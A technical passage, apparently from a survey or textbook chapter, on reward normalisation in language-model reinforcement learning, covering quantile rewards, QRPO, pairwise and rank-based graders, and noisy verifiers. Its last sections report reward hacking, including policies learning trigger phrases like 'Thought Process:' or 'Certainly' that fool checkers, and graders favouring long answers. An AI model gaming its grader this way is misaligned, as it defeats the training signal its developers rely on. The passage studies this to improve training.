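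The weak drift penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.005, probably made the raw-score result worse. In separate runs, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of a policy trained on raw scores. Shrinking the reward has a similar effect, because the same penalty is then larger relative to the reward. Using only one coefficient may also have hurt the log-sigmoid's result, since Wang and colleagues tried a range of values and found that the log-sigmoid improved on raw scores.

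More direct tests compared centred and uncentred versions of the sigmoid and of a similar function, the hyperbolic tangent. The centred versions reached consistently higher win rates. One reference per prompt worked about as well as ten, and much better than the sigmoid of the raw score. Without centring, an offset in the scores can almost erase the gap between two responses. In the running example, centring gives scores of 1.0 and 2.0 average sigmoids of 0.38 and 0.62, a gap of 0.23 before rounding. With an offset of 5 and no centring, the same two responses get 0.9975 and 0.9991.

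Fu and colleagues also prove that the variance of the critic's targets is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is PPO's discount factor. At their setting of $\gamma = 0.999$, this limit is one million, which is too high to explain the stability they observed.

The gains were smaller under GRPO. On a dialogue dataset, Llama-3.1-8B reached a final win rate of about 62% with Preference as Reward and 52% with raw scores, but Qwen3-4B reached about 81% with Preference as Reward and 84% with raw scores. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that the method works largely by stabilising the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO also removes prompt offsets and the overall scale, so the sigmoid can change only the pattern of advantages within each group.

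Even with PPO, the method raised the quality of the best checkpoint only slightly. Its main benefit was that quality stayed high for longer, so the trainer had more time to stop before reward hacking began.

### Quantiles and the uniform distribution

A quantile gives every prompt the same zero point and the same scale. Let $F$ be the function that gives, for any score, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. A response's quantile is $F(r)$. If scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, then for any $u$ between 0 and 1

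$$\Pr\big(F(r) \le u\big) = \Pr\big(r \le F^{-1}(u)\big) = F\big(F^{-1}(u)\big) = u$$

The quantiles of the starting model's responses are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.29 on every prompt, whatever the reward model's units.

Balashankar and colleagues use this quantile, with ties counted as half, as their calibrated reward. They also prove that it doesn't change under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks responses well but gives them similar scores, like the one in Razin and colleagues' experiment, would therefore be as useful for training as one with well-spread scores. However, like dividing by a group's standard deviation, using the quantile gives full weight to random differences between nearly equal responses.

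A useful estimate of a quantile takes more references than a useful estimate of a mean. With $K$ references, the estimate of a true quantile $q$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$. For the quantile of 0.75 in the example, the standard deviation is 0.22 with four references and 0.04 with 100.

Balashankar and colleagues used 100 references per prompt and calculated that scoring them took about 29% of total training time. That figure assumes 80 epochs. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two, scoring the references takes 100 units per prompt and training takes 240. With two epochs, scoring the references would take 94% of the total.

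Using the quantile directly as the reward for PPO gave a better trade-off between win rate and drift than earlier methods on helpful and harmless dialogue, and a similar one on summaries. It also performed about as well as a restricted version of GRPO with the same total number of sampled responses. Transforming the quantile can adapt the reward to how the policy will be used. If users will sample four responses and keep the best, a reward of $e^{10u}$, where $u$ is the quantile, gives more weight to the highest quantiles. In that setting, exponential rewards of this kind raised the win rate over the best earlier method by up to 3 points on helpfulness and 8 on summaries.

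For verifier marks, the reward depends heavily on how the method treats ties. Suppose the starting model passes with probability $p$. If a tie counts as half, a pass gets $1 - p/2$ and a failure gets $(1-p)/2$. The gap is 1/2 on every prompt, and the reward is the same as subtracting $p$ from the mark, halving, and adding 1/2. If a tie counts in full, a pass gets 1 and a failure gets $1-p$, so the gap is $p$. On a hard prompt, where $p$ is small, a pass then gets almost no more reward than a failure.

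### A normaliser in closed form

Knowing the distribution of the reward in advance allows a different kind of training. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

If $Z(x)$ were known, the trainer could adjust the policy until the left side matched the right for each stored response, without sampling from the policy during training. But $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over everything the starting model might write, and a few very high scores dominate that average. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate takes about $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, or $2.7 \times 10^{43}$.

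Their method, QRPO, replaces the score with its quantile. The quantile is uniform, so the average becomes a simple integral:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this gives $\beta \log Z = 0.77$ on every prompt. QRPO then minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the rearranged formula. A response above the 77th percentile has a positive target and becomes more likely, while one below it becomes less likely. The new response in the example has a quantile of 0.75 and a target of −0.02, so its probability should hardly change. The best possible response should become ten times as likely, and a median one should fall to about 7% of its starting probability.

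Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that also train on stored responses but learn from pairs. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on which of two responses is better, SimPO does the same but adjusts for length, and REBEL fits the difference between the two scores. Each method had a tuning budget of 225 trained models. The first four columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last shows the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

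| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every column, though often by a small margin. These results support QRPO as a way to use stored responses, but the comparison doesn't include PPO or GRPO, so it doesn't show that QRPO can replace sampling from the policy.

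The best QRPO chat models used only one reference per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference, a quantile can only be 0 or 1. One reference was enough on Magpie-Air because a stronger model had written the training responses, and most of them would beat any number of references. When the starting model wrote the training responses, performance kept improving with more references.

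The LeetCode result needs some care to interpret because QRPO counts ties in full. On a problem where every reference fails all the tests, a new solution that also fails them all gets a quantile of 1 and a positive target. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate normaliser for rewards with only a few possible values, but it doesn't change how QRPO counts ties.

### Two good responses in one pair

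Matrenok and colleagues object to learning only from differences between responses. Suppose a stored pair contains responses with scores of 3.0 and 6.0, both better than every reference. A method that trains on the difference makes the 6.0 response more likely relative to the 3.0 response. This can make the 3.0 response less likely than before, even though the policy would improve by writing more like it. QRPO gives both responses a quantile of 1 and makes both more likely.

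The objection applies mainly to stored pairs. When the policy samples its own responses, a good response is sometimes grouped with a better one and sometimes with a worse one, so the errors average out. A fixed pair from a stronger model has the same error every time the trainer uses it. Differences alone would be enough to find the best policy if the data covered every possible response. With limited data, the policy can match the required difference by making both responses less likely, which may shift probability to unscored responses.

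QRPO avoids this only if $\beta$ is large enough. In one preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At $\beta = 0.1$, training raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. At $\beta = 0.01$, the threshold for gaining probability rises to about 0.95, and both became less likely, as they often do with DPO. QRPO's best chat results came from $\beta$ values as low as 0.0003, where nearly every response loses probability and the policy improves only because the worse ones lose more. Matrenok and colleagues observed that such runs improved quickly but later deteriorated sharply, and advise against values this small when a model must keep many different skills.

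### When references go stale

Stored references reflect the starting model, so they become less useful as the policy improves. If the policy's average on the example prompt has risen from 1.5 to 3.0, a response that scores 2.0 is well below average, but subtracting the stored mean still gives it +0.5. A group baseline removes this error. With REINFORCE and no other baseline, nearly every response gets a positive multiplier, so the policy tends to repeat whatever it has just sampled. PPO's critic can learn to predict the rise in scores, but with a delay.

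The sigmoid shrinks the reward differences between responses at high scores. Responses that score 1.0 and 2.0 differ by 0.23 in reward, while responses that score 5.0 and 6.0 differ by only 0.02. The drift penalty doesn't shrink with these differences, so it eventually stops the policy from moving further.

Quantiles can lose the signal completely. Suppose a prompt has four references, the starting model's scores are normally distributed, and training raises their mean by two standard deviations without changing the spread. The chance that all eight new responses in a group beat every reference then rises from 0.2% at the start of training to about 32%. When this happens, all eight get a quantile of 1 and an advantage of zero, the same problem that verifiers have with easy prompts.

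Shen et al. and Matrenok et al. both suggest training in rounds, with the latest policy supplying the references for the next round. Matrenok et al. show that $N$ rounds at a given $\beta$, each starting from the previous round's best policy, lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta/N$, while keeping each step small. This result assumes that the reward is the same in every round. QRPO's reward is a quantile measured against the references, so it changes when they do, and the result holds only approximately.

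New references are harmless if the trainer only subtracts their mean, because the optimum doesn't depend on it. It is reasonable to replace them once the policy's average score differs from the stored mean by about as much as its scores vary within a prompt. With a sigmoid or a quantile, new references also remove the limit on high scores and start rewarding them again. Fu and colleagues found that the average sigmoid agreed well with DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 and less well above that, so 0.8 is a sensible level at which to check the policy with an independent judge. New references let training continue if the judge's ratings are still improving, but otherwise they would push the policy further towards scores that no longer reflect quality.

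None of these papers compares refresh schedules. Frequent refreshing also loses the computational savings of stored references. A trainer who replaces them at every step samples a new group from the current policy for each prompt, as GRPO does.

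## Using graders that compare responses

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from comparisons but scores each response separately. A grader can instead read two or more responses to the same prompt together and judge only which is better. There is no prompt offset to remove, because the grader never gives a response an absolute score. A policy gradient still needs a number for each response, so the trainer has to turn the comparisons into rewards.

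### A yes/no question about two responses

In Pairwise-RL, a method from ByteDance, Xu and colleagues compare each new response $y$ with one stored response to the same prompt, the anchor $y^*$. The grader is a language model they trained on about 262,000 human preferences. It reads the prompt, both responses, and a question asking whether one response is better. Its judgement is the probability it gives to "yes" or "no" as the next word.

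Language models used as judges often have position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the pair. Pairwise-RL counters this during the grader's training by putting both orders of every pair in the same batch and penalising disagreement between the two answers. During RLHF, the method again uses both orders and averages the results:

$$R(x,y) = \tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes} \mid y \text{ first}) + P(\text{no} \mid y^* \text{ first})\big]$$

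Suppose the new response's true win probability is 0.70, but the grader adds 0.10 for whichever response comes first. The probability of "yes" is then 0.80 when the new response comes first. When the anchor comes first, "no" favors the new response, and its probability is 0.60. The average is 0.70, so the bias cancels. A response identical to its anchor always averages 0.5.

On ByteDance's own test pairs, the grader picked the better response 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for an ordinary reward model. On prompts unlike its training data, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%, and on RewardBench the two were about equal. Even after training, the order of the two responses affected the grader's accuracy, which on the unfamiliar prompts was 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other.

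Xu and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with Pairwise-RL and with ordinary PPO. The Pairwise-RL version scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for the PPO version. It averaged 72.3 on eight public benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for PPO. Its largest gains were 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test that needs little prior knowledge, and 3.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 1.5 points lower than PPO on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 0.5 lower on the reasoning benchmark BBH.

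These gains can't all be credited to comparing responses, because PPO used raw scores, whereas Pairwise-RL used a bounded win probability against an anchor. Fu and colleagues had already improved on raw scores by using the sigmoid of score differences from an ordinary reward model. Running PPO with that reward and the same anchors would show how much the comparing grader adds.

### An anchor the policy cannot see

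Xu and colleagues created each anchor by sampling $n$ responses to the prompt from the starting model and keeping the one that an ordinary reward model scored highest. In tests on a smaller policy, the overall result was 39.2 with a single random response as the anchor, 40.7 with the best of five, 41.7 with the best of 30 and 41.2 with the best of 50. When $n$ is very large, the highest score is more likely to be a reward model error.

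Using the worst of five responses as the anchor gave 40.1, better than using a random one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to stability. Random anchors are good on some prompts and poor on others, so a win probability of 0.7 means different things on different prompts. This brings back something like a prompt offset, which the critic has to learn.

The critic has to predict a win probability that depends on the anchor, but the policy doesn't receive the anchor when it generates a response. Xu and colleagues tried two solutions. In one, the critic receives the anchor as input. In the other, it doesn't, and its training targets come from an ordinary reward model fitted to reproduce the comparing grader's judgements. Giving the critic the anchor produced better results on five of six skills, including reasoning (39.5 against 36.8) and coding (18.9 against 15.8).

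The condition from *Le Critique* allows a critic to use a stored anchor, because the anchor doesn't depend on the policy's next token. The anchor is fixed for each prompt, so it only helps the critic predict the average reward on that prompt. This addresses Xu and colleagues' worry that a critic with more information than the policy will bias training.

### Turning ranks into rewards

With several responses, a trainer can put them in order and base the reward on each one's rank. Niu and colleagues do this in a method called RLRR, short for reinforcement learning with relative rewards. If $k_i$ is the rank of response $i$ among $G$ responses, with 1 for the best, the reward is

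$$R_i = \frac{G-k_i}{G-1}$$

Four responses therefore get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. The table shows the advantages four groups would get from their scores instead.

| Group | Scores | Minus the mean | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8, 1.3, 1.7, 2.2 | −0.7, −0.2, 0.2, 0.7 | −1.36, −0.39, 0.39, 1.36 |
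| Offset of 10 | 10.8, 11.3, 11.7, 12.2 | −0.7, −0.2, 0.2, 0.7 | −1.36, −0.39, 0.39, 1.36 |
| One outlier | 0.8, 1.3, 1.7, 9.0 | −2.4, −1.9, −1.5, 5.8 | −0.71, −0.56, −0.45, 1.72 |
| Nearly equal | 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The rank reward gives all four groups the same advantages. Adding an offset to the scores doesn't change the advantages, but subtracting the group mean already ensures that. The benefit is clearer in the group with the outlier, where the second-best response gets a negative advantage from its score but a positive one from its rank.

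But ranks treat the nearly equal group, whose order is close to random, the same as the ordinary one. This amplifies noise, just as dividing by the standard deviation does. Ranks also discard the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within a group.

Ranks also can't show whether a whole group is good or bad. If people would rate four responses between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, the best still gets an advantage of 0.5, the same as the best of four responses rated between 3.6 and 3.9. Any method that subtracts the group mean has this property to some extent. It is usually harmless, since the aim is to favour the best responses the policy can currently write, but the reward doesn't show when the policy has mastered a prompt.

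### The same order at different scales

Ranks don't require a special grader. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, use an ordinary reward model and keep only the order of its scores. The best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(k_i-1)}{G-1}$$

In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set each response's reward to the fraction of its group, including itself, that scores no higher than it does. Four responses with different scores get rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which become 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375 after subtracting the mean.

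Without ties, these advantages differ from RLRR's rank reward only in scale. For groups of eight, the root-mean-square advantage is 1.31 in GOPO, 1 in GRPO and 0.29 in Group Preference Reward Shaping. The scale matters mainly because it sets the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the same penalty coefficient, the penalty is about a quarter weaker relative to the reward in GOPO than in GRPO, and 3.5 times as strong in Group Preference Reward Shaping as in GRPO.

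That may explain part of what the two papers found. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. After the same number of steps, GPT-5 preferred the 8-billion-parameter GOPO model's summaries over the GRPO model's 52% to 61% of the time, and its chat responses 46% to 59% of the time. Choi and colleagues also prove that GOPO's gradients are noisier and larger than GRPO's in small groups, and link this to faster drift from the starting model.

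When Zhu and colleagues trained with GRPO, the reward model's scores rose but the responses became excessively long and repetitive. Their own method avoided this. Averaged over two policies, it beat the starting model 63.0% of the time on summaries and 65.0% on dialogue, compared with 55.0% and 55.6% for GRPO. Its results also varied less across reward models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Removing outliers and the stronger relative penalty may each have helped. Rescaling GRPO's advantages to the same size would separate the two explanations.

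Group Preference Reward Shaping counts ties in full. With a verifier, this shrinks the reward for rare passes, as it does with quantiles. If only one of eight responses passes, it gets an advantage of 0.11, compared with 0.875 from subtracting the group mean alone. The method averaged 47.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, nearly the same as GRPO's 47.0%.

### Ordering responses with equal marks

RLRR also has a version for tasks with a verifier. It keeps the mark and adds a small bonus for rank:

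$$R_i = \text{mark}_i + 0.1\tanh\Big(\frac{G}{k_i}-1\Big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent keeps the bonus below 0.1, so a failed response can never get a higher reward than a passing one. If four responses all pass, their rewards are 1.100, 1.076, 1.032 and 1. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the advantages are 1.23, 0.63, −0.51 and −1.35. The division turns small bonuses into full-sized advantages, and the update would make two correct responses less likely.

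Niu and colleagues therefore clip the advantages:

$$A_i^{\text{clip}} = \begin{cases}\max(A_i,\,-0.001) & \text{if the response is correct}\\ \min(A_i,\,0.001) & \text{if it is incorrect}\end{cases}$$

In the example, the two lower-ranked correct responses now get −0.001, so the update hardly affects them directly. The rule also matters in mixed groups that use only the rank reward. If three of four responses are correct, the third-ranked one is correct but would still get −0.17 without clipping.

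The order comes from a ranking reward model that reads four responses at once. Niu and colleagues trained it on lists that always rank correct responses above incorrect ones. An ordinary reward model ordered responses with equal marks, but a stronger language model ordered them if the reward model had contradicted the correct answers. During RL, the trainer reorders each group to put correct responses first, and shorter correct responses ahead of longer ones, with length measured in steps of 2,048 tokens. The ranking model's order is kept only among incorrect responses and among correct responses in the same length step.

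The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks and two logic benchmarks.

| Method | Mathematics, 1.5B | Logic, 1.5B | Mathematics, 8B | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| RLRR, mark plus rank | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| RLRR, rank reward | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The ranking model contributed little of this gain. In a separate test on four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and RLRR averaged 38.0%. RLRR still averaged 37.5% when it ordered responses with equal marks at random, so about 70% of its gain over GRPO did not depend on knowing which of two correct or two incorrect responses was better.

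Clipping could explain how a random order helps. In an all-pass group it removes nearly all the negative advantages, so the update makes passes more likely overall. In an all-fail group it removes nearly all the positive ones, so the update makes failures less likely. This resembles Nie and colleagues' fixed +1 and −1, except that the strength varies between responses. But when Niu and colleagues tried a fixed baseline of 0.5 with GRPO, accuracy dropped significantly, so pushing whole groups in one direction doesn't always help.

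The gain also depends on group size. Averaged over the eight mathematics benchmarks, RLRR scored 1.0 point higher than GRPO with groups of eight responses, but both scored 55.4% with groups of 16, where fewer groups have the same mark for every response.

On writing tasks, which have no verifier, replacing reward-model scores with ranks raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. With the ranking reward model, the score reached 81.3. The rank formula can't explain this much larger gain because it was the same in all three cases. The gain may come from the ranking model reading the responses together or from its training data.

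### The cost of comparing

The number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size. Comparing a pair in both orders takes two grader calls, and each call processes both responses. The table shows what grading a group of eight responses requires.

| Method | Grader calls | Responses read |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response separately | 8 | 8 |
| One list of eight | 1 | 8 |
| Two lists of four | 2 | 8 |
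| One of the eight as anchor, both orders | 14 | 28 |
| A stored anchor, both orders | 16 | 32 |
| Anchor comparisons, then a knockout, both orders | 28 | 56 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 112 |

The full order of eight responses is much harder to predict than the order of four, because eight responses have 40,320 possible orders and four have only 24. RLRR splits groups of eight into two lists of four. If the four best responses fall in the same list, the model ranks the fourth best last in that list, which gives it the same rank as the worst response in the other list. Lists seem to take the least compute, but position bias can affect them too, and averaging over many presentation orders would remove the saving.

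In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how many pairs of responses a grader needs to compare. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips, using groups of eight responses and the same grader, and either compared each response with a single anchor response or compared all pairs. Judges then compared the model's plans with stored reference plans. The model's win rate was 16.4% before RL, 27.8% after training with one anchor and 32.9% after training with all pairs. Comparing responses with a single anchor shows how much better each one is than the anchor, but is less informative about how two responses of similar quality compare with each other.

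A knockout tournament reached 32.5% with half as many comparisons as comparing all pairs. It first compares every response with an anchor, the policy's greedy response, and uses the results to make the strongest responses less likely to meet in the early rounds. Each match then eliminates one response. Fewer good responses get a low rank just because they met another good one early.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues against comparing responses during RL. It uses preference pairs to train a grader that critiques a single response and then scores it. In the paper's training runs, grading took 210 seconds per step with this grader, 560 with a grader that compares pairs and 133 with a Bradley-Terry model.

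Among graders with 32 billion parameters trained on the same preferences, Song and colleagues' grader averaged 77.1% accuracy on two benchmarks, close to the pairwise grader's 77.7% and well above the Bradley-Terry model's 71.6%. Most of the pairwise grader's lead over the Bradley-Terry model therefore doesn't depend on seeing both responses at once.

### When to compare and when to keep the mark

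Comparing responses helps most when no verifier exists and the policy's responses have become too similar to score reliably one at a time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, single scores fell between about 0.8 and 0.9, and rescoring the same response changed its score by about as much as scores differed within the group. Dividing by the standard deviation then amplifies mostly noise. Their tournament method won 41.8% of comparisons on trip planning, against 16.4% for GRPO with single scores. But the GRPO grader read only the final answers, while the tournament grader also read the reasoning and tool calls, so the difference overstates the benefit of comparing.

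When the verifier is reliable, its marks should decide every group that contains both passes and failures. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Arena* by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science problems. Their method uses the verifier's marks in mixed groups and a language-model judge only in groups with identical marks. The table gives average results on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

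| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 46.3 |
| Judge scores each response, all groups | 47.3 |
| Judge compares all pairs, all groups | 51.6 |
| Judge scores each response, identical marks only | 51.3 |
| Judge compares all pairs, identical marks only | 53.5 |
| Judge compares some pairs, identical marks only | 53.9 |

In groups containing both correct and incorrect responses, letting the verifier's marks take precedence over the judge's comparisons improved the result by 1.9 points. Without the marks, a judge can rank a well-presented wrong solution above a clumsy correct one. In groups where every response had the same mark, having the judge compare responses gave a result 2.2 points higher than having it score them separately.

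The version in the last row compares each new response with the best, median and worst of those already finished, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. A group of eight needs at most 18 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues judge each pair once in random order instead of twice. This halves the number of calls but turns position bias into noise. Only 43% of groups went to the judge, so the average across all groups was 7.7 comparisons. The policy also generated about half as many responses per step as in the verifier-only run, which discarded uniform groups and had to replace them.

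The judge in these runs had 685 billion parameters, so generating fewer responses doesn't necessarily reduce total computation. Some of the gain may also come from the knowledge of good solutions stored in such a large model. Training with judges of 122 and 235 billion parameters still gave substantially better results than using the verifier alone, but both judges were far larger than the policy.

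## Scoring errors that a baseline cannot remove

On prompt A from the earlier example, the policy averages 1.5, so a response that scores 0.8 gets an advantage of −0.7 and becomes less likely. That is the right update if the score is accurate. But if the response deserved 2.0, its advantage should have been +0.5, and only a better score would help, because the baseline is correct in both cases.

### Verifier errors that occur at random

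Let $R^*$ be the mark a response deserves and $R$ the mark it gets. Suppose the verifier passes a bad response with probability $c_0$ and fails a good one with probability $c_1$, regardless of anything else about the response. The expected mark is then $c_0$ for a bad response and $1-c_1$ for a good one, which a single formula covers:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid R^*] = c_0 + (1-c_0-c_1)\,R^*$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this and uses it to correct GRPO's updates. Subtracting the policy's average mark removes $c_0$, which is the same for every response, and leaves $(1-c_0-c_1)(R^*-p)$, where $p$ is the true success rate. The errors shrink the true advantage but keep its sign as long as $c_0+c_1$ is below 1. At 1 the marks carry no information, and above 1 training makes good responses less likely.

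With $c_0 = 0.1$ and $c_1 = 0.2$, bad responses get an average mark of 0.1 and good ones 0.8. If $p = 0.5$, the overall average is 0.45, so good and bad responses have expected advantages of +0.35 and −0.35 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. For the earlier two-response policy with the mean subtracted, these errors cut the average update at $p = 0.5$ from 0.25 to 0.175 and raise its variance from 0 to 0.031, and 15% of draws push the policy in the wrong direction. A baseline of 0.45 gives the lowest variance of any constant baseline here.

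False passes do the most damage on hard prompts. At $p = 0.05$, 70% of all passes are false. On a prompt that the policy never solves, a group of eight contains at least one false pass 57% of the time. A trainer who discards groups with uniform marks still keeps these groups, which add only noise.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what such errors do over a whole GRPO run. Writing $J$ for $1-c_0-c_1$ and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the observed marks, they find that the success rate changes at a speed of

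$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The sign of $J$ determines whether the policy ends up right or wrong, and its size affects only the speed. The model leaves out sampling noise, clipping and the drift penalty. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems with artificial errors, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

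Real training runs stop long before the theory's endpoint, so slower learning usually means a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists Rad and colleagues' scores at $J = 0.3$ as 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for clean marks. False passes may lower the score more because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and a larger divisor makes the update smaller. At $p = 0.15$, a false-pass rate of $c_0 = 0.6$ and a false-failure rate of $c_1 = 0.1$ give a standard deviation of 0.48, while swapping the two rates gives 0.35.

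Some models also tolerate wrong marks better than others. The survey describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which reversing the marks on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, $(R-c_0)/(1-c_0-c_1)$ averages to the correct mark. In the example, a pass becomes 1.29 and a failure −0.14. But the correction only shifts and rescales the marks, so GRPO's centring and division cancel it completely. Cai and colleagues therefore skip GRPO's normalisation step when they apply the correction.

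The other correction needs only $c_1$. It multiplies the gradient by $c_1$ for a pass and by $c_1-1$ for a failure, which is equivalent to subtracting a fixed baseline of $1-c_1$. At $c_1 = 0.2$, the multiplier is +0.2 for a pass and −0.8 for a failure. To estimate $c_1$ during training, a small language model re-checks about a tenth of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

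| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Small language model as judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with re-checking | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Re-checking and correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

Re-checking alone made three of the four models worse, so the gain probably comes more from the new baseline than from better marks. A fixed baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Their correction resembles Nie and colleagues' fixed values of +1 and −1, but penalizes failures more than it rewards passes.

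### Errors that depend on the response

Suppose a reward model adds 1.2 to every long response, and the prompt also has an offset of 5.

| Response | True score | Reward model's score | True advantage | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Short and partly right | 1.4 | 6.4 | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| Long and vague | 1.0 | 7.2 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Long and wrong | 0.6 | 6.8 | −0.65 | −0.05 |

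Centring removes the offset of 5 and the average length bonus of 0.6, but the long responses are still scored 0.6 too high and the short ones 0.6 too low, so the vague response gets the largest positive advantage. Sampling more groups doesn't help, because the same error recurs in each one. The bonus cancels once all four responses are long, but by then the policy has learned to write long responses.

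If $e(x,y)$ is the grader's average error on a response and $g$ the response's log-probability gradient, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R^*+e)\,g\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R^*] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[e]$$

Training therefore rewards increases in the average error as if they were gains in quality. In the special case of random verifier errors, the average is $c_0-(c_0+c_1)p$, which falls as the policy improves, so its gradient opposes the true gradient and shrinks it. A length bonus has its own gradient, which can point in any direction.

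Overall error rates don't show which kind of error a grader makes. On MATH-500, according to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. The language model's $J$ is about 0.5, high enough for learning if its errors were random. But a policy can often learn to trigger those errors. In one run the survey describes, stock openings easily fooled the judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

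Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic tasks to test how a checker's false passes affect training. When the checker passed any response containing "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When it instead passed responses that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. The damage depended on how often the policy already used the trigger and how much advantage it gained by doing so.

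Not every false pass leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in weak test suites for code. The share of false passes stayed flat or fell during training, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts for a positive $J$. Yet close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a group of tasks that an audit before training could identify.

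Cai and colleagues also made errors depend on format. Their simulated verifier passed 20% of wrong answers. It failed 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in risky ones, such as decimals. Although $J$ was positive for both formats, uncorrected training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the correction that uses only $c_1$ raised it to 31.9%. A fixed baseline can't remove a preference for one format, so much of the loss probably came from unstable training rather than from the bias.

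### Training on random rewards

If a coin toss decides each mark, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are both 0.5 and $J$ is zero, so the policy should learn nothing. But when researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards in 2025, its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they used true marks. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

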